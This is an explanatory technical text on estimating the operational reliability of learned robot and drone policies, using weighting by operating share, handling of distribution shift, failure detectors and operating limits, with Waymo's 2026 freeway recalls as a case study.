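Automation can reduce the human work needed for repeated real trials. Zhou and colleagues built robot stations in which one trained model judges success and another policy resets the scene. One station ran about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed a person only three times. However, in a check of 50 trials, the system wrongly counted three as successes. Errors at that rate would raise the measured real success rate by 6 percentage points, and the correction would spread this error across the whole map. The success rate also fell after about eight hours of continuous work, which the researchers attribute to overheating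 motors. A developer who automates the real trials should therefore have a person review a random sample of the recordings, and run the map's cells in random order so that wear does not affect some more than others.

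## Calculating reliability for the conditions of operation

Corrected success rates show where a policy does well, but an operator who plans a service also needs to know how many deliveries will succeed overall. That figure draws on both maps. The simulator map provides each cell's success rate p(c), and the logs behind the probability map provide the cell's operating share O(c). Reliability in operation is then

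R = Σ O(c) p(c).

Software engineers have long weighted test results this way and call the operating distribution an "operational profile". *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to neural networks by dividing the possible inputs into small cells.

The developer should not also multiply each success rate by the cell's unfamiliarity score, because the simulated runs already include any failures that unfamiliarity caused in the simulator.

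### The drone's reliability in operation

Suppose the developer of the invented drone has 1,000 new runs with the original mix of test conditions, and the rates are already corrected for simulator error. None took place in gusts at night.

| Cell | Successes | Success rate | Operating share | Contribution to reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 686 of 700 | 98% | 40% | 39.2 points |
| Gusty | 180 of 200 | 90% | 30% | 27 points |
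| Dark | 55 of 100 | 55% | 20% | 11 points |
| Gusty and dark | Not tested | Unknown | 10% | 0 to 10 points |

The test average is 921 in 1,000, or 92.1%. Weighted by the operating shares, the three tested cells contribute 77.2 percentage points. The untested tenth of operating conditions could add between 0 and 10 points, so reliability in operation is between 77.2% and 87.2% before accounting for sampling error.

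The standard error of the 77.2 points is √(Σ O(c)² p(c)(1 − p(c)) / n(c)), where n(c) is now the number of test runs in the cell. This comes to 1.2 points, which widens the range to about 75% to 90%. The dark cell accounts for 69% of the variance but has only a tenth of the runs, so more dark runs would reduce the sampling error fastest. But most of the uncertainty comes from the untested cell, so the developer should test it first.

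It is reasonable to assume that gusts do not help the drone in the dark. The success rate in the untested cell is then at most 55%, and the upper end of the range falls from 87.2% to 82.7%. The developer should state this assumption beside the result, since no test supports it. Leaving out the untested cell and rescaling the other shares would give 85.8%, but this assumes that the drone does as well in gusts at night as it does on average elsewhere, which is unlikely.

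The more unevenly the policy performs across conditions, the more the shares matter. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o got 90.9% of answers right in one reading test and 55.2% in another. Its weighted score is 87% if the harder test represents 10% of use and 59% if it represents 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change lowers its weighted score only from 89% to 85%. The paper's discussion of its plots ranks GPT-4o second of four models on the harder test, which contradicts the 55.2%, but the principle doesn't depend on that figure.

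### How many runs the result is worth

The same calculation can give each run an importance weight w, as in the tests for rare failures. Here the weights equal the ratios in the coverage table: 0.57 for calm runs, 1.5 for gusty ones and 2 for dark ones. Unequal weights make the result less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer runs. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted runs would be as informative:

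(Σ w)² / Σ w².

For the drone, this is 900² / 1,078.6, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 751. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that this approximation works when the weights are nearly unrelated to the results. Here they are related, because the dark runs have both the largest weight and the least predictable outcome. The actual standard error of the result corresponds to about 686 runs.

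The developer can calculate the effective sample size before testing, since it depends only on the shares. *ProxPI* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives it as K / (1 + χ²), where K is the number of runs and χ² measures the distance between the two distributions. For the drone, χ² is 0.33 across the three tested cells and infinite when the untested cell is included. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) states the underlying condition that anything that can occur in operation must have some chance of occurring in the test.

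Giving a condition a very small chance of being tested is hardly better than giving it none. Suppose one of the 700 calm runs had taken place in gusts at night instead. It would have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would drop to about 90. That single run would represent a tenth of all deliveries, so its success or failure would change the estimate by 10 percentage points. With 50 runs in gusts at night and 650 in calm air, the effective sample size would be about 772.

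Weights can grow much larger when they multiply over a series of decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used the records of stroke patients to estimate how well a learned treatment policy would do. Its weights corrected for differences between the policy's choices and the doctors'. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴, and the 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of only about 94. Capping the weights at 10 made them less variable. But with one of the study's two reward definitions, two methods of estimating the policy's benefit then differed by 0.055, which exceeded the study's limit of 0.02.

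The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, asked three language models to read the official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times each. They kept 267 of the 270 results but put the effective sample size between 9 and 267, because a model that misreads one page tends to misread it every time. When they counted chemicals instead of runs, they could no longer tell whether a majority vote of the three models was less reliable than the best model alone. Similarly, a developer who flies ten simulated routes 100 times each has tested only ten routes.

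### When the operating shares are uncertain

Because the operating shares are only estimates, Tunctürk and colleagues suggest a range for each. If m of M logged deliveries fall in a cell, its expected share lies between m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s), where s sets how much prior opinion counts. With 10 of the drone's 100 deliveries in a cell and s = 2, the range is 9.8% to 11.8%. This range accounts for different prior opinions but not for chance variation in the log, so the 95% confidence interval given earlier, about 5% to 18%, is a safer choice.

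To find the lowest reliability that a set of ranges allows, the developer starts every cell at its smallest share and gives the remainder to the worst cells first. Suppose the ranges are 30–50% for calm, 25–35% for gusty, 15–30% for dark and 5–15% for gusts at night. The smallest shares add up to 75%. Of the remaining 25 points, 10 go to gusts at night and 15 to the dark cell. If every delivery in gusts at night fails, reliability is 68.4%, compared with 77.2% for the original shares.

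Extra tests can protect against uncertain shares. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, studied this for nuclear reactor shutdown systems, which must pass every test. They show that if the operating shares differ from the test shares, the upper limit on the failure rate grows by a factor of roughly the largest ratio of operating to test share. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of which involve one rare type of event.

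| Tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000, with the expected shares | 0.1% |
| 3,000, if the rare event is 10 points more common | 4.0% |
| 300 more tests of the rare event, same change | 0.22% |
| 300 more tests of each of the five types, same change | 0.1% |

Increasing the number of tests by 10% therefore removes most of the problem, provided the developer knows which share is in doubt.

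Alternatively, the developer can allow any shares within a stated distance of the expected ones. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) shows that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expected distribution is at most D, the failure rate rises by no more than √(D/2), which is 10 percentage points when D is 0.02. If we again assume that the drone always fails in gusts at night, the largest possible increase is 6.4 points. It occurs when the shares change from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to about 35%, 27%, 22% and 16%. The formula is therefore conservative, but few operators could say whether 0.02 is a realistic distance.

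*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) calculates the average result over the worst group that makes up at least a given fraction of cases. In finance, this kind of average is called conditional value at risk. The drone's worst fifth of deliveries consists of all those in gusts at night and half of the other night deliveries, and has a success rate of 27.5% if the untested deliveries all fail. One can also calculate the largest group whose success rate could fall below a required level. For a requirement of 70%, that group is about 74% of deliveries, so even a large majority of customers could get inadequate service.

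Such worst cases can be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example in which, in the worst case, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. It recommends varying only a few meaningful quantities. For the drone, one such quantity is the share of night flights, which rises in winter. If it grew from 30% to 45%, and the frequency of gusts by day and by night did not change, the lower end of the range would fall from 77.2% to 68.5%.

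### Limits that tolerate a stated amount of shift

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) assumes only that the true failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, so the conditions that will change need not be known. The upper limit on the failure rate in operation is the upper limit calculated from simulation plus α. In the drone's unweighted test, 79 of 1,000 runs failed, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 9.5%. Setting α to 5 percentage points raises the limit to about 14.5%.

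But the operating shares imply a failure rate between 12.8% and 22.8%, which is 5 to 15 points above the 7.9% in the test. A tolerance of 5 points would be enough only if the drone almost never failed in gusts at night. The developer should therefore correct for known differences by reweighting, and use α for the differences that remain.

Ignoring a shift becomes riskier as the number of simulator runs grows. Suppose the failure rate is 7.9% in the simulator and 12.9% in operation. With 20 simulator runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is at least 13.9% even if none fail, so it is always above the operational rate. With 1,000 runs, the limit is close to the simulator's rate, so it is almost always below the operational rate.

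The researchers tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot by changing how much its starting position varied. Whenever the failure rate rose by no more than α, the limit held at least as often as intended. Both versions of the robot were simulated, so the experiment supports the mathematics but does not show how to choose α for a real robot. The researchers suggest choosing it from past experience or by comparing simulated trials with real ones, and acknowledge that this may be difficult.

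### When success within a cell changes

Reweighting assumes that the success rate within each cell is the same in tests and in operation. This assumption can fail if the map omits a condition that affects success, such as parcel weight. Suppose the drone succeeds in gusts with 95% of light parcels and 70% of heavy ones. In the tests, 80% of parcels were light, which gives the 90% in the table. If only half are light in operation, the success rate in that cell is 82.5%, and the range for the drone's overall success rate drops by about 2 percentage points.

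Weights based only on wind and light cannot correct this, because they treat all gusty runs alike. More runs in the same mix would only confirm the 90%. If the developer had logged parcel mass, weighting each gusty run with a heavy parcel by 3.75 and each gusty run with a light parcel by 0.94 would give the right answer. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) proves more generally that a change in how often a hidden cause occurs can change the results under the observed conditions, even if every cause still has the same effect.

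A hidden condition can have a very large effect on reliability. In *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026), repositioning objects as in *LIBERO-PRO* cut a simulated robot's success rate from 99.6% to as little as 10.2%. A map with no axis for object position would have shown 99.6% for every position.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, derive a limit on the error from hidden conditions:

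largest error = ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The developer can calculate σ, which measures how much results vary within the known cells, and ν, which measures the size of the weights, but has to assume the other three values. C_Y is how strongly the hidden condition affects the results, C_D is how much it would change the weights, and ρ is how closely those two effects coincide. In the parcel example, the limit for the tested cells is 2.5 points, which equals the true error only because the example specifies everything about the parcels. In practice, the developer could assume that a hidden condition matters as much as a known one, such as darkness. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) also gives evidence that the size of the observed shift helps to predict the size of the unobserved one, so a site with very different wind and light may well differ in other ways too.

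Reweighting can also make an estimate less accurate when the records are faulty. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. Reweighting reduced the error in the model's estimated F1 score from 0.12 to 0.01 when customers really became less active, but increased it from 0.09 to 0.16 when a simulated database fault recorded half the customers as inactive. Similarly, if a broken wind sensor recorded gusty deliveries as calm, the developer would give the calm cell too much weight and overestimate the drone's reliability. The developer should check the operating log for such faults before calculating shares.

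### When an average is the wrong figure

The overall average is of little use to a clinic that orders only on calm nights, for which the drone's success rate is 55%.

If every condition has to meet a standard, each cell needs its own test. *CORE-RL* accepts a policy under a given level of noise only if the upper limit on its failure rate is below the required maximum. Suppose the drone may fail in at most 15% of deliveries. It passes easily when the results are pooled, with an upper limit of 9.5%. When each cell is judged separately, calm daylight passes, the gusty cell just passes with an upper limit of 14.2%, and the dark cell fails. Gusts at night cannot pass because that cell has not been tested. However, the chance that at least one of the three 95% limits is wrong can be as high as 14%. Keeping that chance at 5% requires about 98.3% confidence in each limit, which raises the gusty cell's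 limit to about 15.5%, so that cell fails too.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. The developer can therefore count harmful failures, such as collisions near people, separately. The table shows what this might look like for 10,000 deliveries, with 95% intervals in brackets.

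| Cell | Deliveries | Expected failures | Harmful failures in the test | Expected harmful failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4,000 | 80 | 0 of 700 | 0 (0 to 21) |
| Gusty | 3,000 | 300 | 4 of 200 | 60 (16 to 151) |
| Dark | 2,000 | 900 | 1 of 100 | 20 (1 to 109) |
| Gusty and dark | 1,000 | Unknown | Not tested | Unknown (0 to 1,000) |

The dark cell has three times as many expected failures as the gusty one but a third as many harmful ones, perhaps because the drone usually turns back when it cannot detect the target. The intervals overlap, so the developer needs more runs to be sure how the two cells rank.

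When failures cost money, the average cost can also be misleading. Suppose 960 out of 1,000 flights cost nothing, 30 cost $200 each and 10 cost $20,000 each. The average cost is $206. The value at risk at 95%, the smallest amount that at least 95% of flights do not exceed, is zero. The conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 5% of flights, is $4,120. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager give upper limits for all three measures, and note that value at risk does not reflect how bad the worst cases are. An operator who could not afford several $20,000 accidents should therefore not rely on value at risk.

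## Setting operating limits and noticing when they are left

An overall reliability figure helps an operator decide whether to run a service. To decide when and where the drone may fly, the operator has to go through the maps cell by cell. For each cell, the operator can permit flights, permit them with supervision, collect more data, retrain the policy or forbid flights.

### A decision for each cell

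The choice depends on the required success rate. Suppose again that the drone may fail in at most 15% of deliveries. Simulated success in a cell counts as high if its lower confidence limit is above 85%, and as low if its upper limit is below 85%. If the interval includes 85%, the developer should run more simulated flights. Coverage counts as good if the cell has at least k training episodes, where k comes from a learning curve.

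| | High simulated success | Low simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| **Good coverage** | Permit once some real flights agree with the simulator, and supervise if a failure could hurt someone | Forbid for now, and check that the task is possible before retraining |
| **Poor coverage** | Collect real data under supervision before permitting | Forbid for now, add the cell to the training and test again |

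Given the success rates in the previous section, the operator can permit flights in calm daylight. It is sensible to supervise flights in the gusty cell, which passes by less than one percentage point and where four of the 20 failures were harmful. The policy needs retraining for the dark cell, where it succeeded 55 times in 100. The drone should not fly in gusts at night until the developer has at least simulated those conditions.

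Supervision helps only if the supervisor can act in time. At 10 m/s the drone covers 50 m in five seconds. A person watching several drones on a screen can recover one that has lost its way, but probably cannot prevent a collision.

### High simulated success with poor coverage

The hardest decision concerns a cell where the policy had little relevant training but does well in simulation. Suppose the operator wants to fly over snow-covered ground in daylight. Training included no snow, yet 96 of 100 simulated flights succeed. The drone may navigate by GPS and hardly use its view of the ground, in which case snow makes no difference. Or the simulator may have made the ground white but left out the glare that dazzles a real camera. More simulated flights would narrow the interval around 96% in both cases, but would not show which explanation is right.

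The developer can settle the question with real flights. If 19 flights all succeed, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is above 85%. Thirty flights with at most one failure support the same conclusion. The developer has to choose between these tests in advance, and a good policy is more likely to pass the longer one. A drone with a true success rate of 96% would pass the first test 46% of the time and the second 66%. The flights should begin in the mildest version of the condition, such as thin snow over an empty field, with a pilot ready to take over.

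### Signals that the drone has left its permitted cells

A limit on paper is useful only if the drone or its operator can tell when the drone has crossed it. Four kinds of signal can help:

| Signal | What the drone checks | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measured conditions | Whether gusts, light and parcel mass are within the declared limits | Conditions for which the drone has no sensor |
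| Unfamiliar inputs | How far its camera images are from those in training | Changes that do not show in the images |
| Inconsistent actions | Whether each new plan agrees with the last one | Steady pursuit of a wrong plan |
| Stalled progress | Whether it is getting closer to the target fast enough | Sudden failures, such as a collision |

Measured conditions are the easiest to check, but the threshold needs a margin. If the wind limit is 12 m/s, the wind estimate can be wrong by 1 m/s, and gusts can strengthen by 2 m/s during the flight home, the drone should turn back when the estimate reaches 9 m/s. The flight home or an emergency landing also has to work in the conditions that triggered it, so the developer should map the success rate of those manoeuvres too.

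The other three signals concern the policy itself. None reliably reveals a blind spot, because the policy can act consistently and seem to make progress while missing an important difference.

### Checking actions and progress

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation, combines a detector of inconsistent actions with a detector of stalled progress. The policies in the tests plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans partly cover the same moments. Two plans can differ harmlessly if the robot could pass an obstacle on either side. The first detector, STAC, therefore samples a batch of plans at each step and compares the batches. Its score is

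η = Σ D(πᵢ, πᵢ₊₁),

where D is the statistical distance between batches i and i + 1 over the actions they share. STAC raises an alarm when this running total exceeds a threshold.

Setting the threshold requires no examples of failure. Agia used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real one, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their final scores. If later successful runs come from the same distribution, at most about 5% of them should cause a false alarm. Guaranteeing a 5% limit requires at least 19 runs. With ten, even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most one in 11, or 9%. The score grows throughout a run, so a drone developer should set separate thresholds for long and short routes.

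The second detector passes a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The prompt includes a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and the model outputs whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o, now an old model, took 14 seconds on average to reply. With a single image instead of a video, it classified every run as a failure.

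Agia tested the detectors on two simulated robots closing a box, sometimes of a size not seen in training, and on a real robot pushing a chair. The box test also included, for comparison, a detector of unfamiliar inputs based on the policy's own image features.

| Detector | Box: failures detected | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures detected | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent actions (STAC) | 99% | 6% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
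| Stalled progress (GPT-4o) | 77% | 9% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Alarm from either of these | 100% | 13% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 94% | 30% | Not reported | Not reported |

With unfamiliar box sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. The detector of unfamiliar inputs raised a false alarm in all of these successful runs, while STAC did so in only 7% of them.

The box failures in the table mostly involved erratic movement, which STAC is suited to detecting. In other simulated tests, where robots mainly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing, STAC alone detected 44% of failures. Adding the video model raised this to 93%, but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The chair results fit this pattern, but they include only ten successful runs, so the combined detector's actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

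The value of an alarm also depends on the cell. Suppose a detector for the drone had the combined rates from the box test. In 1,000 calm daylight flights, it would catch all 20 failures but also raise about 127 false alarms, so only 14% of its alarms would be genuine. An operator who aborted a flight at every alarm would lose far more deliveries to false alarms than to failures. In the dark cell, where 45% of flights fail, 86% of the alarms would be genuine. In cells where failures are rare, the developer may therefore want a higher alarm threshold or a mild response, such as a call to the supervisor.

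Agia acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to detect failures, and that it detects them as they occur instead of predicting them. It also needs a policy that plans ahead and can produce a range of plans, because STAC has nothing to compare when a policy outputs one fixed action at a time.

### Agents that reassess their own chances

An alarm does not tell the operator how likely the delivery is to succeed from that point on. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, had a simulated delivery robot recalculate its chances whenever an observation surprised it. Before setting off, the robot simulates the task many times, calculates its confidence of success and stores what it expects to observe at each step. On the way, it compares each observation e with those predictions using the surprise index:

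SI(e) = Σ p(x), summed over all outcomes x with p(x) < p(e).

If the index falls below 0.05, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position and reports a new confidence.

Suppose the robot's model gives a 60% chance of seeing no craters, 25% of seeing one, 11% of seeing two and 4% of seeing three. If the robot sees two, only the 4% outcome is less probable, so the index is 0.04 and the robot reassesses. If it sees one, the index is 0.15 and it carries on. Even when the predictions are right, the robot will see two or three craters 15% of the time and reassess needlessly. That is acceptable because a reassessment takes only some computing time, but such a sensitive trigger would be a poor reason to abort a delivery.

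In the experiment, the robot could choose among three destinations on a 50 by 50 grid with craters and patches of dust. Reassessing its chances after the start made no difference when the obstacles stayed in place. When the obstacles moved without warning at the tenth step, robots that reassessed completed significantly more of their 100 deliveries than robots that assessed only at the start.

The robot's internal simulation matched its world exactly except for the positions of obstacles it had not yet detected. A real drone's simulator has other errors, and rerunning it to reassess confidence repeats them. If the simulator omits camera noise at night, the drone may detect that its images differ from what was predicted, run the simulation again and report the same unjustified confidence. Conlon and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work.

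*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by splitting an agent's self-confidence into five factors. Its example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang.

- **Expected outcome** is how likely the truck is to meet a set standard, such as arriving on time without meeting the gang.
- **Solver quality** is how good its chosen plan is, given that it has limited computing power to look for a better one.
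- **Model and data validity** is how well its model of the roads and the gang matches the real ones.
- **Alignment with user intent** is how well its reward reflects what the user wants.
- **Past experience** is how it has done on earlier tasks.

The simulator map already estimates the expected outcome, and the coverage map relates to past experience. Keeping the factors separate lets a dispatcher see that a truck has a good expected outcome but a doubtful model. However, Israelsen and colleagues show how to calculate only the first two factors and describe the other three as fundamentally challenging. Model validity is the factor an operator most needs when conditions change, because an expected outcome calculated with a wrong model is unreliable. For now, paired trials are better evidence of model validity than the agent's own assessment.

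The same paper gives a useful example of how to word an operating limit. It says the truck, for a given configuration and road network, can safely avoid the gang while carrying 200 kg of doughnuts over 80 km at up to 50 km/h, provided its roadside sensors are between 0 and 30 °C. A dispatcher can check each of these conditions before departure.

### Waymo's freeway driving in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows what can happen when an agent does well on average but badly in one condition. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's own analysis, which found that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than comparable human drivers over 271 million miles. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

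*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the claim that the cars are safer overall. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below the human rate. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. According to Auto Service World, the study did not cover freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in that period, so its average is not evidence about freeway driving, which Waymo later introduced in five areas.

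Waymo paused freeway driving in May 2026. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) reports 13 incidents involving closed freeway work zones and a recall of 4,000 cars. Waymo updated its software and was about to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the federal recall notice and reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated the software again.

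Three cars also drove into a construction closure on US Route 101. Wilkins places this a few days after the November update, but Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to 5 November, the day before the update. If the later date is right, the update did not prevent the incident. Potter also describes a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic.

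On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The department will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued on city streets. On 19 November it filed two recalls affecting all 4,488 cars, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 28 November, the closed-lane recall still had no final fix and the cars remained off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

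The 82% and the ban are compatible because closed freeway lanes make up a tiny part of 271 million miles, so even very poor behaviour there would hardly change the average. Giving freeway closures their own cell would not reveal the problem if the cell counted only injury crashes, since Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. A map for this purpose would have to record how often a car stays out of closed lanes when it encounters them. Calculating that rate requires the number of closures the cars handled correctly, as well as the eight or eleven incidents.

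California's limit covers all freeways, although the problems occurred mainly at closures. A limit of "no closed lanes" would have relied on the cars to recognise closures, which they had failed to do. An operating limit has to use a condition that the agent or operator can reliably detect before it matters, even if that also rules out many safe journeys.

The case also shows how long it can take to confirm a repair. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, then even without a repair the fleet would go a week without an incident about 22% of the time, and two weeks about 5% of the time.

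### Updating the map with results from operation

Each real delivery adds evidence about one cell. The operator needs to log every flight, not just the failures, and use the map's definition of success. The IIHS crash study had difficulty with both. US companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. They also judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough for a human driver to have reported them.

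The partial-pooling formula can combine simulated and real results. Suppose the corrected success rate in the gusty cell is 90%, with a standard error of 6.7 points. This estimate carries as much information as about 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.067² = 20 real flights, 18 of them successful. If 40 of the next 50 real flights succeed, the new estimate is (18 + 40) / (20 + 50), or 83%. This is below the required 85%, so the operator should stop unsupervised flights in gusts and investigate. If the true rate were 90%, 50 flights would produce 40 or fewer successes only about 2.5% of the time.

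Operating results become biased once the operator avoids cells where the policy performs poorly. The drone's delivery success rate, averaged over the three tested cells and weighted by their operating shares, is 85.8%. If the operator forbids night flights, the average rises to 94.6%, although the policy is no better. Success rates should therefore be compared cell by cell.

Avoidance also keeps the operator from discovering that a cell was wrongly forbidden, because no flights take place there. Failures will reveal a cell that was wrongly permitted. Suppose a developer tests each cell 20 times and forbids any cell with 16 or fewer successes. A cell with a true success rate of 90% has a 13% chance of being forbidden, and results from operation will never correct the decision.

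Selection can happen within a permitted cell too. If dispatchers cancel flights when gusts approach the limit, the results for "gusty" will mostly describe moderate gusts. Supervisors also change the outcomes by taking over. Suppose in 100 gusty flights, 87 succeed without help, 3 fail and the supervisor takes over in 10. Without a supervisor, the success rate would have been between 87% and 97%. Simulating each takeover from the moment it happened can narrow that range, if the simulator is accurate for those situations.

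To keep learning about forbidden cells, the developer has to test them deliberately, for example with night flights over an empty field and a safety pilot. Choosing the routes and times at random keeps the pilot from favouring easy ones. Similarly, Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter. The developer needs to record such results separately, because they describe the policy together with its supervisor. For the same reason, IIHS left 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes out of its driverless rate. The operator should also note which version of the policy each decision applies to, and test the forbidden cells again after retraining.
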